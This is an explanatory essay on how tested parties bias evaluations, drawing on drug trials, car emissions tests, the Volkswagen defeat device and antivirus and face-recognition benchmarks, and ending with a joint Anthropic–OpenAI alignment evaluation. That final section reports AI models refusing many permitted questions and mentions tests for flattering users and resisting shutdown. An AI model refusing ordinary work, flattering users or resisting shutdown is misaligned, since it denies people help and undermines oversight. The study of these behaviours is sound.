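There is much more evidence on medicines, where the maker often designs, runs and pays for the test. Most of this evidence is observational. Nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, so researchers have to compare the trials that companies chose to fund with those that others funded.

The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. For the 2017 version, Lundh and colleagues gathered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption*, a later article on the industry's influence, those papers draw on more than 8,000 trials. The main results are risk ratios, which are how often something happened in industry-sponsored studies divided by how often it happened in the others.

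| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. The estimate for harms is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

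Industry-sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means hiding from patients or staff who receives which treatment. The two groups did not differ on the other standard checks of a trial's methods, such as how investigators randomised patients and whether they followed them up. An inspector who judged the studies only by these checks would have had no reason to trust the sponsored ones less.

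The pattern persists in newer work. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Heavily cited trials are probably more successful than most, so the gap between the two percentages is more informative than either percentage alone.

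### How a trial with true data can favour its sponsor

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) covers 42 reports of trials that directly compared newer schizophrenia drugs from different companies. Two doctors rated the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials without knowing the drugs' names or the sponsor, and the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27. Companies testing the same pair of drugs reached opposite conclusions, and the results in the title can't be a true ranking because they are circular.

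A sponsor can affect a trial's result without inventing data, through any of the choices it makes before the first patient receives treatment.

The sponsor of a drug trial chooses the comparator. A new drug looks better against a placebo or a weak rival than against the best available treatment. If the sponsor's drug is known to cause little weight gain, a trial that compares weight gain against a drug known to cause a lot will predictably favor the sponsor's drug.

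The sponsor of a drug trial also sets the doses. Evidence from the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses caused more movement disorders with no extra benefit. Some trials nevertheless allowed 10 or 12 milligrams. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 milligrams in its own trials, while Heres and colleagues found that competitors consistently went higher. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, below its most effective dose of 20. Some drugs also need a gradual dose increase, so in a short trial the rival may reach its full effect first.

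The choice of patients can bias the comparison further. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs arrived. If a trial admits patients whom risperidone has already failed to help, the comparison is biased against risperidone. Reports seldom stated whether investigators had excluded such patients.

The sponsor also decides what counts as success. Some trials set out to show only that a drug was not much worse than its rival, and in two of them a drug could meet that standard with little more than 60 per cent of the rival's effect. After the data are in, authors can choose which analysis to put in the abstract and which side effects to leave for the last paragraph.

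Heres and colleagues considered most of these biases subtle and did not accuse the sponsors of deliberately misleading anyone. They said that only rerunning a trial without the suspect feature could prove that the feature had changed the result. Among other remedies, they suggested asking the maker of the rival drug what dose range and schedule to use, much as an AI developer might advise an evaluator on a harness. The maker's advice would also be self-interested, but it would at least protect the drug from an unfair dose.

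Pooling trials from opposing sponsors may also help. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, which combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants, found olanzapine more effective than both risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone more effective than quetiapine. These results put the three drugs in a consistent order instead of a circle. But the sponsors' biases may not have cancelled out, since a company that funds more or larger trials has more weight in the average.

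### Whether sponsors simply test better drugs

Companies can reply to the Cochrane figures that trials are expensive, so a sensible company funds one only when it expects its drug to do well. Its trials would then succeed more often even if every one were fair. The pooled ratios can't confirm or rule out this explanation, because the industry-funded and independent trials may have tested different drugs.

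Head-to-head drug trials answer part of the objection, since the same drug can't be both better and worse than its competitor. As well as the antipsychotic trials, there are trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* looked at industry-funded statin trials and found that the odds of a result favouring the test drug were about 20 times higher when its maker had funded the trial. The confidence interval runs from 4 to 93, so the direction of the association is much clearer than its size.

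*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same pair of drugs under different funding. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's measured effect was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was involved. This sponsorship effect was about half the size of the average advantage over the placebo or weakest drug in a trial, which was 0.35 standard deviations.

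The companies' reply is partly right. Oostrom finds that they do test more effective drugs, but also pick weaker comparators. Her estimate of 0.17 excludes both effects because it compares only trials of the same pair. The estimate is still 0.14 after adjusting for time since approval, which could matter because drugs might look better early on, when their makers fund more of the trials. The antipsychotic trials alone are too few to give a clear result.

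Her explanation differs from that of Heres and colleagues. Differences in dose, trial length and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness account for only about 4 per cent of the sponsorship effect, though the share could be as high as 45 per cent. Her data also omit some things a sponsor can adjust, such as how closely staff monitor patients. Unpublished trials seem to matter more. She had results for only 23 per cent of the 163 relevant antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, which suggests that about four trials were run for every one she could see. She filled in the missing trials by sampling repeatedly from the 77 unpublished ones she had. This shrank the sponsorship effect by about 50 to 90 per cent, depending on how many missing trials she assumed.

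If that is right, much of the bias is best-of-N selection among whole trials. Oostrom also finds a smaller effect after 2005, when leading medical journals began to refuse trials that had not been registered before enrolling patients. But rules and attitudes on publishing results were changing in the same years, so registration may not account for the whole decline.

### What carries over to product samples

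The tested party did not send in an unusually good specimen in any of these studies. A factory in Gujarat can't substitute a cleaner factory for the test, and there is no suggestion in these studies that sponsors put better olanzapine in the trial capsules than in those sold by pharmacies. The Gujarat experiment is most relevant to arrangements like the one for toys, in which the manufacturer picks and pays the laboratory. The drug trials are relevant to configuration, since a dose is a setting, and to tests whose results are never published. Neither provides an estimate of how much a golden sample would distort a result.

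Repeat checks can work in other settings only if the checker can get the product independently of the tested party. In Gujarat, the colleges visited the plants unannounced. If each plant had instead filled the sample bottles for both the auditor and the college, their results could have matched perfectly even though the waste water leaving the pipe was much dirtier than the samples. A confirmatory test on a car that the manufacturer delivers has the same weakness. A checker testing necklaces can avoid it by buying one in a shop.

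## Retests of products bought or borrowed after approval

For cars, the closest equivalent to retesting a product bought in a shop is measuring how much fuel ordinary owners burn. European researchers have done this for cars built since 2001 and compared the results with the official figures, which come from laboratory tests on cars that manufacturers prepared. They report the gap as the percentage by which carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions on the road exceed the official value. Nearly all the carbon in fuel leaves the exhaust as CO2, so a gap in emissions is also a gap in fuel use.

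### How the gap grew

*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues, 2015) combined eleven sources from six countries, covering nearly 600,000 cars. They included drivers' fuel logs, company fleets' fuel-card records and motoring magazines' road tests. The average gap between official and real-world fuel consumption rose from about 8 per cent in 2001 to 40 per cent in 2014. Estimates for 2014 ranged from 28 to 54 per cent, so the exact size is uncertain, but every source showed an increase.

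Changes in driving can't explain the rise. On Spritmonitor.de, a German website where owners log their fuel use, drivers can describe their driving style. The gap was typically 9 percentage points smaller for economical drivers than for balanced drivers, and 7 points larger for speedy drivers. It grew in all three groups, and by 2014 even the economical drivers emitted 29 per cent more than the official figure.

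The fall in official emissions explains only a little of the growth in the gap. As official emissions fell, a constant difference in grams would have become a larger percentage of them. Tietge and colleagues calculated that a constant difference of 15 grams per kilometre would have raised the Spritmonitor gap from 8 to 12 per cent, but the gap reached 37 per cent.

From 2017 the European Union replaced its old test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), with a faster and stricter one called the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, followed the gap across the change. Their figures for petrol and diesel cars, including hybrids that do not plug in, are:

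| Year of registration | Official test | Source of road figures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NEDC | Drivers' logs | 4% |
| 2016 | NEDC | Drivers' logs | 37% |
| 2018 | WLTP | Drivers' logs | 8% |
| 2021 | WLTP | Meters in the cars | 18% |
| 2023 | WLTP | Meters in the cars | 19% |

The jump between 2018 and 2021 comes largely from the change of source. The gap in drivers' logs was only 11 to 12 per cent for 2021 to 2023, probably because the logs mostly cover private cars, whose owners pay for their own fuel.

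### Getting a low figure within the rules

Under the NEDC, a manufacturer tested one car to represent a whole family of models. This was very often a light car, according to *Supporting analysis on real-world light-duty vehicle CO2 emissions* (Ligterink, Smokers and colleagues, 2016). The testing had two stages, and the manufacturer had some freedom in both.

The first stage is the coast-down test, which takes place on an outdoor track. The driver accelerates the car to about 120 or 130 kilometres an hour, puts it into neutral and lets it roll, while instruments record how long it takes to slow from one speed to the next. The force holding the car back, which engineers call the road load, is the car's mass times its deceleration. If a 1,500-kilogram car takes 9 seconds to slow from 105 to 95 kilometres an hour, the road load is about 460 newtons. If it takes 10 seconds, the road load is about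 420 newtons.

In the second stage, the car stands in a laboratory with its wheels on rollers, and technicians set the rollers' resistance to match the road load measured at the track. If the measured load is too low, the engine does too little work throughout the test. Manufacturers rarely repeat the coast-down while a model is in production, so favourable conditions on one day at the track can affect the official figure for years.

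A manufacturer could lower the road load by choosing and preparing the tyres, waiting for suitable weather or finding a better track. The NEDC rules allowed some benefit from a sloping track, and some track operators advertised low rolling resistance. In the laboratory, the manufacturer could run the car in beforehand, start with a well-charged battery so that the engine had less charging to do, or fit pre-series parts that differed from those in production cars. The driver could also deviate slightly from the prescribed speeds. Ligterink and colleagues calculated that a very skilled driver or a robot could use this tolerance to avoid about 3 per cent of the energy lost in braking, although they had no evidence of how often manufacturers did so.

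### How much comes from the car and how much from the road

The gap between a car's official and on-road results reflects both the manufacturer's choices and everything the official test leaves out, such as air conditioning, cold weather and motorway speeds. Repeating the official test on a different car removes most of the effect of those other factors.

TNO, a Dutch research organisation, had been retesting cars since the 1990s, using the official road loads. Between 1996 and 2004, some of its results were above the manufacturers' figures and some were below. In more recent tests, its results averaged 13 grams of CO2 per kilometre higher, when a typical new car's official value was around 120. Ligterink and colleagues concluded that manufacturers were now getting the lowest result that the margins of the test allowed, though TNO could not fully work out how.

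Those retests took the official road load as given, so they could not detect a coast-down test that had understated it. *Official vs. Real-World Road-Load Parameters in EU Vehicle Efficiency Testing* (2016), a study by the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), compares official road loads with measurements that independent laboratories made on 19 car models in use. The measured load was higher for all 19. Using the measured loads raised the CO2 figures by between 0.7 and 14.5 per cent, with an average of 7.2 per cent.

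Combining the two figures gives a rough estimate. Thirteen grams on 120 is about 11 per cent, and 1.11 × 1.07 is about 1.19, so the choice of car and the conduct of the tests might account for a gap of 19 per cent, about half of the 37 per cent that private drivers saw in 2014. The two figures come from different cars and years, so the true share could be well above or below half.

Published estimates differ on how much of the gap comes from testing. Tietge and colleagues attribute over three-quarters of the 2014 gap to road loads (about a quarter) and laboratory practices (more than half). Ligterink and colleagues instead describe four causes of similar size: optimised testing, driving conditions, equipment that the test ignores, and technology that works better in the test than on the road. For example, a system that stops the engine when the car is stationary helped a great deal in the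 NEDC, where the car stood still for more than a fifth of the time. The higher estimate relies on the literature and on experts' judgements about each loophole, while the lower one uses fleet-wide data and avoids generalising from individual models.

None of this work isolates the effect of the choice of car. TNO's 13 grams include the effects of both a specially prepared car and a specially conducted test, which nobody outside the manufacturer can easily separate. The part due to a golden sample alone must be smaller than 19 per cent, perhaps much smaller.

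The road-load study also looked at some of the same models in the United States, where the official road loads understated CO2 emissions by only 1.8 per cent on average. EPA publishes every official road load and retests some cars. In Europe the coast-down results were confidential, and when ICCT asked six national authorities for road-load data, only the French and German ones supplied any. The prospect of a retest probably led manufacturers to report more accurate figures in the United States, although the two test procedures also differed in other ways.

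### Meters in every car

Since 2021, new cars with engines in the EU have had to carry a meter that records lifetime fuel use and distance. Garages read the meters during servicing, and some cars transmit the readings to the manufacturer. Díaz and colleagues used readings from 7.8 million cars.

Manufacturers collected all of those readings and passed them on, and they must also show that the meters are accurate, so they still have a role in the evaluation. But they can't choose the driver, the route or the weather. The sample is not random. It covers about 42 per cent of the relevant cars registered in 2021 but only 13 per cent of those from 2023, and expensive models that transmit their data may be over-represented among the newer cars. Weighting each model by its registrations lowers the gap for 2023 from about 23 per cent to 19 per cent.

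The meters showed a far larger gap for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery charged from the mains or on petrol or diesel. Those registered in 2021 emitted 265 per cent more than their official figure, and those registered in 2023 emitted 401 per cent more. The European Environment Agency (2026) published a further year of readings in September, covering 9.9 million cars and vans registered from 2021 to 2024. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis by the campaign group T&E, puts plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 at 145 grams per kilometre on the road, against 24 in the official test. Conventional cars emitted 169 on the road, only 24 grams more than the plug-in hybrids.

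Sample choice has little to do with this gap. A plug-in hybrid's official figure is an average of its emissions with a charged battery and with an empty one, weighted by an assumed share of distance driven on electricity. If the rules assume 85 per cent electric driving, a car that emits nothing on its battery and 160 grams per kilometre on petrol has an official figure of 24 grams. If its owner manages only 20 per cent, it emits 128. Díaz and colleagues identify this assumption as the main cause of the gap. A retest of a randomly chosen plug-in hybrid under the official rules could therefore match the manufacturer's result and still understate emissions on the road by a factor of five or six.

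The effect on climate policy is considerable, because the EU bases manufacturers' targets on official CO2 figures. Excluding zero-emission vehicles, average official emissions fell by 16 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while estimated average emissions on the road fell by 1 per cent.

### Hyundai and Kia: the best runs in place of the average

In 2012 EPA ran its own coast-down tests on production cars from many manufacturers. Several Hyundai and Kia models had higher road loads than the companies had reported, some substantially higher.

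EPA then examined how the two companies, which shared a testing group, had produced their figures. EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014) lists several practices that had a cumulative effect. The companies tested only in a temperature range where their cars rolled further, and prepared the tyres for the best result. In some cases they relied mainly on runs with a tailwind. They also used favourable results from a large number of runs instead of the average.

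The last of these is best-of-N selection. If repeated runs of one car vary with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, the lowest of 27 runs will be about 4 per cent below the average, even though every run is genuine. A confirmatory test could catch the error only if EPA repeated the coast-down itself, because testing the same car on rollers set to Hyundai's figure would reproduce Hyundai's result.

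Hyundai and Kia had overstated fuel economy by between one and six miles per gallon, depending on the model, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Reaches Settlement with Hyundai And Kia*. They corrected the ratings in November 2012 and set up a scheme to reimburse owners. Two years later they agreed to a $100 million civil penalty, or about $85 for each of the nearly 1.2 million cars involved. They also gave up emission credits worth over $200 million and agreed to spend about $50 million on preventing a repeat. They did not admit breaking the law, and in the consent decree, published by the California Air Resources Board, or CARB (2014), they maintain that their coast-down procedures complied with it.

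The settlement required the companies, until they had reformed their testing, to audit cars from their own fleets using a separate team in the United States that could not see the original test data. Seeing that data could have led the team to repeat tests until they gave the expected result.

### Volkswagen: a car that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars would have passed a laboratory retest no matter who had chosen them, because their software turned the emissions controls fully on only during an official test. US regulators call such software a defeat device. According to the EPA violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Steering helps distinguish a test from normal driving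 because nobody steers a car while its wheels turn on a laboratory's rollers.

Perez-Richet and Skreta modelled this kind of falsification. Random sampling does not protect against it, since every car on sale had the software. Neither the in-use tests that manufacturers run nor EPA's own tests on used cars had detected the problem.

ICCT asked West Virginia University to measure emissions from European diesel cars sold in the United States. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 with portable equipment that sampled the exhaust on the road, and the cars failed outside the laboratory. They had covered between about 4,700 and 15,200 miles before testing. The researchers drove them on several routes typical of Californian cities and their surroundings, and took one on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington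 State. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* also describes laboratory tests of two of the three cars at CARB.

On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Differences in traffic or driving style could not plausibly explain such large ratios, so testing three cars was enough to reveal a problem, though not to show how many models had it or whether it was deliberate. CARB and EPA investigated those questions for more than a year, until Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015.

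The university's emissions centre, CAFEE, later said that luck had played a major part. Nobody involved had set out to find a defeat device. The centre proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to its slides (CAFEE, 2019).

### What regulators changed

On 25 September 2015, a week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA notified manufacturers in writing that it was adding checks for defeat devices to its confirmatory tests, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). Such checks work only if manufacturers cannot predict them. If EPA published a second fixed driving cycle, a programmer could write software to recognise that one too.

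Europe had relied much more heavily on approval before sale. The European Union (2017) regulation introducing the WLTP allowed less flexibility in the test and required more technical information, so that independent parties could reproduce a manufacturer's result. A later law on CO2 standards, Regulation 2019/631, requires national authorities to verify official values on vehicles already in use, as the European Commission explains in a report on the new fuel meters.

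Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, added market checks for safety and emissions. Each member state must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year, with a minimum of five. A country that registered 2.8 million vehicles must therefore run at least 70 tests, including at least 14 for emissions. The Commission can also test vehicles itself and fine a manufacturer up to 30,000 euros for each vehicle that breaks the rules. These are too few tests to measure each model's failure rate, but manufacturers can no longer be sure that a vehicle won't be tested again after approval.

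Manufacturers still had an incentive to optimise for the test after these reforms. Before the WLTP took effect, Ligterink and colleagues warned that manufacturers would choose the most favourable of its many options. They also suggested that a manufacturer might recommend a higher tyre pressure in the owner's handbook, so that lower rolling resistance would officially count as normal. Dutch figures from TNO (2025) show that the gap for petrol and diesel cars shrank until 2022 and has grown since.

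Data from fuel meters allow a different remedy, one that doesn't require proof that a particular test was unfair. The Commission has to assess a mechanism that would adjust a manufacturer's emissions from 2030 if the gap between its test results and real-world use grows. Manufacturers would then gain little from a flattering test, whether the result came from a light car, a smooth track or a clever gearbox. The EU is also revising the share of electric driving it assumes for plug-in hybrids, in two steps in 2025 and 2027. According to T&E, carmakers were lobbying by autumn 2026 to cancel the second step.

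### Qihoo 360: different settings for the laboratory

Antivirus laboratories can download an ordinary copy of a product, which costs them less than it costs a car regulator to obtain an ordinary car. In 2015 three laboratories, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, compared the versions that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had submitted for their tests with those it offered to the public.

The submitted versions had a detection engine from another company, Bitdefender, switched on by default, and Qihoo's own engine, QVM, switched off. Most Qihoo users ran versions with the opposite default settings. In a joint statement that April, the laboratories said that users were probably getting considerably less protection, and more false alarms, than the test results implied.

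Qihoo first acknowledged smaller adjustments, such as directing the product's online look-ups to servers nearer the laboratories. After repeated questions, it confirmed that the engines also differed. The laboratories withdrew the certifications and rankings they had given Qihoo's products that year.

The original tests measured a configuration that few people used, although a user who switched on the Bitdefender engine could have had similar protection. Qihoo only had to change the default settings, and did not need a golden sample or software that recognised the test. The laboratories could have prevented this by downloading the public version at the start and keeping its default settings, but they would also have had to check that the company did not send different updates to their computers.

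### Late, expensive and aimed at suspects

A retest can begin only once the product is on sale. EPA's case against Volkswagen covered cars from model year 2009 onwards, so some had been on the road for about six years before the company admitted anything. Hyundai and Kia's errors were found sooner, but the companies had already sold many of the cars with the wrong rating. Fines and refunds can compensate buyers but don't remove the pollution.

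Cost keeps the samples small. The West Virginia study cost about $23,000 per car even on its reduced budget. At the time of the Volkswagen case, EPA's programme for used cars tested only a few dozen vehicles a year. A sample of that size can reveal a large fault shared by every car of a model, as in the Volkswagen case, but it would often miss a fault that affects only some units, like the lead in CPSC's necklaces.

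Evaluators with small budgets sensibly test products they expect to have problems, which inflates their failure rates. The West Virginia researchers picked European diesels because of existing doubts about them. Two of their three cars were far over the emissions limit, but that proportion cannot be applied to American cars in general.

In 2016 British trading standards officials reported that only three of 400 counterfeit Apple chargers had enough insulation to protect against electric shock. Investigators had bought the chargers online in eight countries and sent them to the safety laboratory UL. The officials also reported that 15 per cent of about 3,000 second-hand electrical goods failed to comply. Neither result is an estimate of the failure rate among chargers or appliances in general.

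An evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing some of its samples at random and reporting their results separately. Suppose a regulator tests 100 models chosen at random and 50 that it suspects, and 2 of the first group and 10 of the second fail. The combined failure rate is 8 per cent, four times the 2 per cent estimated for the whole market from the random group.

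## Joint testing programmes with manufacturers

Evaluators that cannot afford to buy or borrow every item can share testing with the manufacturer. The table compares three joint testing programmes with US tests of new weapons, where the law restricts what the contractor may do.

| | Who picks the item | Who sets it up | Changes during the test | Withdrawal | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
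| Truck engines (EPA) | EPA names the engine family, and the manufacturer finds the trucks | Manufacturer | Manufacturer may repair a truck if a warning light comes on | Manufacturer must take part, but truck owners may refuse | Test data without trade secrets |
| Security software (MITRE) | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor may change settings and face the attack again | Vendor may skip a round | Each vendor's results, unranked |
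| Face recognition (NIST) | Developer | Developer supplies finished software, and NIST runs it | None, but the developer may submit a new version later | Developer may stop submitting | Accuracy of each algorithm, with the developer's name |
| Weapons (Pentagon) | Military | Military | Contractor's staff may do only the work they would do in combat | No full production without the test | Reports to Congress, partly secret |

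### Truck engines

The truck programme grew out of a legal settlement with the engine makers' trade association, announced in EPA's *Notice of a Settlement Agreement with the Engine Manufacturers Association* (2003). Manufacturers agreed to use portable equipment to measure the exhaust of diesel trucks at work on the road. EPA's *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2005) turned the agreement into a rule.

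The Code of Federal Regulations' *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program for Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2005) allows EPA to select up to a quarter of a manufacturer's larger engine families (groups of similar engines) for testing each year. The manufacturer then has 18 months to find trucks with those engines, test them and report the results. The trucks must come from at least two independent sources, do work typical of their kind and have been properly maintained. The manufacturer must report every truck it rejects and why. If its reason is not on the official list, it must notify EPA before rejecting the truck, unless the owner refused to take part.

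Before the test, the manufacturer may do only the maintenance that the owner's manual prescribes. It may also drain the tank and refill it with ordinary diesel. If a dashboard warning light is on, the manufacturer may repair the truck before testing it. If the light comes on during the test, the manufacturer may stop, repair the truck and start again, and only the results after the repair count. This is reasonable for a one-off fault, but if many trucks on the road have the same fault, the results come from trucks in better repair than the fleet. EPA can detect this only from the repair notes, which the manufacturer must include in its report.

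The truck's normal driver takes it on its normal route for a full shift. The manufacturer starts with five trucks and can stop if all five pass, or if one fails and a sixth passes. Otherwise it tests ten in total and can stop if at least eight pass. If a fifth of the trucks in a family would fail, a manufacturer that picked its trucks at random could stop under these rules about 76 per cent of the time. If half would fail, it could stop about 12 per cent of the time. The test therefore usually detects widespread problems but often misses less common ones, even if the manufacturer doesn't choose trucks selectively.

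The main pollutant at issue is nitrogen oxides (NOx). EPA judges a truck on its NOx emissions during "valid events" rather than its total over the shift. A valid event is a period of at least 30 seconds in which the engine runs continuously at fairly high speed and load, excluding periods when certain parts are too cold. Events within the emissions limit must make up at least 90 per cent of the counted time. For an engine with a standard of 0.20 grams per horsepower-hour of work, the limit is 0.45, because EPA multiplies the standard by 1.5 and adds 0.15 for the inaccuracy of portable instruments. A truck with no valid events also passes.

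*A Comprehensive Study of Manufacturers In-Use Testing Data* (2019), by the EPA analysts Hamady and Duncan, reanalysed the data on 44 vehicles that manufacturers had tested under EPA's 2016 orders. Only two vehicles had failed, but valid events made up 7 per cent of the testing time, and several vehicles had none. NOx emissions averaged 0.10 grams per horsepower-hour during valid events and 0.44 over the whole test. When Hamady and Duncan dropped the exclusions for cold parts, more than 10 per cent of the vehicles failed.

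EPA wrote the rule on which periods count, so the manufacturers can't be blamed for using it. The analysts could find the problem because manufacturers had to submit readings for every second of the test, including the periods that did not count. If manufacturers had submitted only pass or fail results, the programme would have looked successful.

EPA's public index, *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program Data for Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines*, lists test orders through 2021. EPA issued none in 2020 because of the pandemic. The 2021 orders covered nine engine families from seven manufacturers, and EPA published the data in September 2024.

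ICCT's *U.S. Heavy-Duty NOx Standards* (2023) explains that, for engines from model year 2027, new rules replace the valid events with a method that covers much more of a truck's driving. Manufacturers will still find the trucks, but the Code of Federal Regulations will require them to notify EPA before rejecting one because of a warning light. Lockridge (2026), in *EPA Proposal Could Ease 2027 Truck Costs and Buying Uncertainty*, reports that EPA proposed in July to keep the stricter NOx limit but delay the longer "useful life" over which engines must meet it. The delay would also affect testing, because the programme excludes trucks past their useful life.

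### Security software

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE staff imitate a known group of attackers on a test network, and security companies try to detect each step with their own products. MITRE describes this as "purple-teaming", an industry term for attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) working together. MITRE publishes the results but does not rank the companies.

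Each vendor installs and configures its own product. If the product misses part of the attack, the vendor can change the settings or detection rules, and MITRE runs the attack again. MITRE marks the results that depend on such a change, so a careful reader can separate them from the first-run results.

Advertisements make the distinction less obvious. Sophos, a British security company, announced that it had detected all 16 steps and 90 sub-steps in the 2025 round and identified the exact technique in 86 of the sub-steps. According to a footnote, the 100 per cent figure comes from the "Configuration Change" run. Trend Micro (2025) also reported full coverage of the major attack steps "after configuration change".

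A result after a configuration change measures how well a vendor can adapt its product to an attack it has just seen. Suppose a product detects 75 of 90 sub-steps, and its engineers then write rules that catch the other 15. If the rules recognise only the particular files or commands that MITRE used, the product will do no better than before against the next attacker. If they recognise a general technique, customers will be better protected, provided the vendor ships the rules to them. Rerunning the same attack cannot distinguish between these cases, but running a different one could.

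The number of vendors taking part in the MITRE evaluations fell from 30 in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Techzine. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not take part that year, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on 12 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025).

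SentinelOne (2025) said it withdrew from MITRE's testing to concentrate on its products and engineering, and Palo Alto Networks gave a similar reason. Exabeam, another security vendor, describes months of preparation for a test in which a good result is a marketing opportunity and a poor one means months of damage control. MITRE (2025) responded by promising more dialogue with vendors in the 2026 round, along with transparency and rigour. More dialogue might bring vendors back, but it could also give them more influence over the test.

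### Face recognition

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, involves developers less in its tests. Developers send NIST finished software, which the agency runs on its own computers without seeing how the software works inside. NIST withholds the photographs used in its main tests, so developers cannot train their software on them.

The tested software may differ from what customers buy. NIST (2018) describes the 127 algorithms it covers as prototypes from suppliers' research laboratories, and NIST (2020) describes later submissions the same way. A prototype might be slower than the commercial version, or include improvements that have not yet reached customers. A police force that buys a company's face recognition system therefore can't assume it will get the accuracy shown in NIST's tables.

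Developers cannot adjust an algorithm during a test, but they can learn from the results and submit another. In 2018 they received technical feedback between phases. NIST reports that seven developers left before that year's third phase and nine new ones joined. The programme now runs continuously. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes a March 2026 update that included two new developers and new submissions from half a dozen returning ones.

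Repeated submission is a slow form of best-of-N selection, though NIST makes it easier to spot by listing algorithms under their developers' names in its reports. Developers cannot memorise the answers because the test photographs are hidden, but a developer that submits often enough can still learn which changes raise its score on those particular photographs.

In February 2023 an algorithm from the French company Idemia matched faces correctly 99.88 per cent of the time in a test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. CloudWalk, SenseTime and NEC each led in other categories, such as photographs taken at border crossings or more than a decade apart. Because there are so many categories, several companies can truthfully advertise a first place from the same report. IDEMIA Public Security (2026)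 announced top results again in August 2026, in NIST's test of searching for one face among many.

### Weapons and the "production-representative" item

US law is much stricter about weapons. The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* requires the military to complete an operational test before a major weapon can go beyond a small initial production run. In this field test, ordinary troops use the weapon under realistic combat conditions. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides how many units of a major new system the military must buy for the test.

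The U.S. Code's *Title 10, Armed Forces* bars the contractor's employees from taking part in conducting this test, except those whom the Pentagon plans to use in operating, maintaining or supporting the weapon in combat. A company's mechanics would make an aircraft look more reliable than it is if they worked on it during the test but not during a war. When they will maintain it in war too, their skill is part of what the military is buying.

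During development, the contractor's engineers run many tests, on their own or with the military, and can use the results to fix the design. The restriction on contractor involvement applies only to the later test that informs the decision on full production.

The items in an operational test are supposed to be "production-representative", meaning that they match what the factory will deliver in every respect that could affect the result, including design, parts, software and manufacturing process. A missile that the contractor's best engineers assembled by hand would not qualify, even if it followed the same drawings, because the production line might introduce faults that the engineers avoided. One purpose of the small initial production run is to supply such items.

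By this standard, EPA's trucks are more than production-representative, since they are production vehicles that customers have already driven. Nobody has shown that NIST's prototypes meet it. MITRE's case is harder to classify because a vendor might enter the same software it sells but with settings that few customers use, as Qihoo did with its antivirus program. The weapons rule suggests a sensible limit, which is to let the vendor's engineers make only the changes they would make for an ordinary customer.

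### Joint tests of AI

In early summer 2025, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models. Each used its own in-house tests, so neither controlled the questions its own models faced. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, looked for behaviour such as flattering users, resisting shutdown and helping with misuse. They ran the tests with some safeguards outside the models disabled, so their results describe the models more than the complete products.

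Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models were overall at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own. The finding is more credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason to flatter a competitor. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in its tests for made-up facts. These refusals reduced the number of false statements but also made the models less useful.

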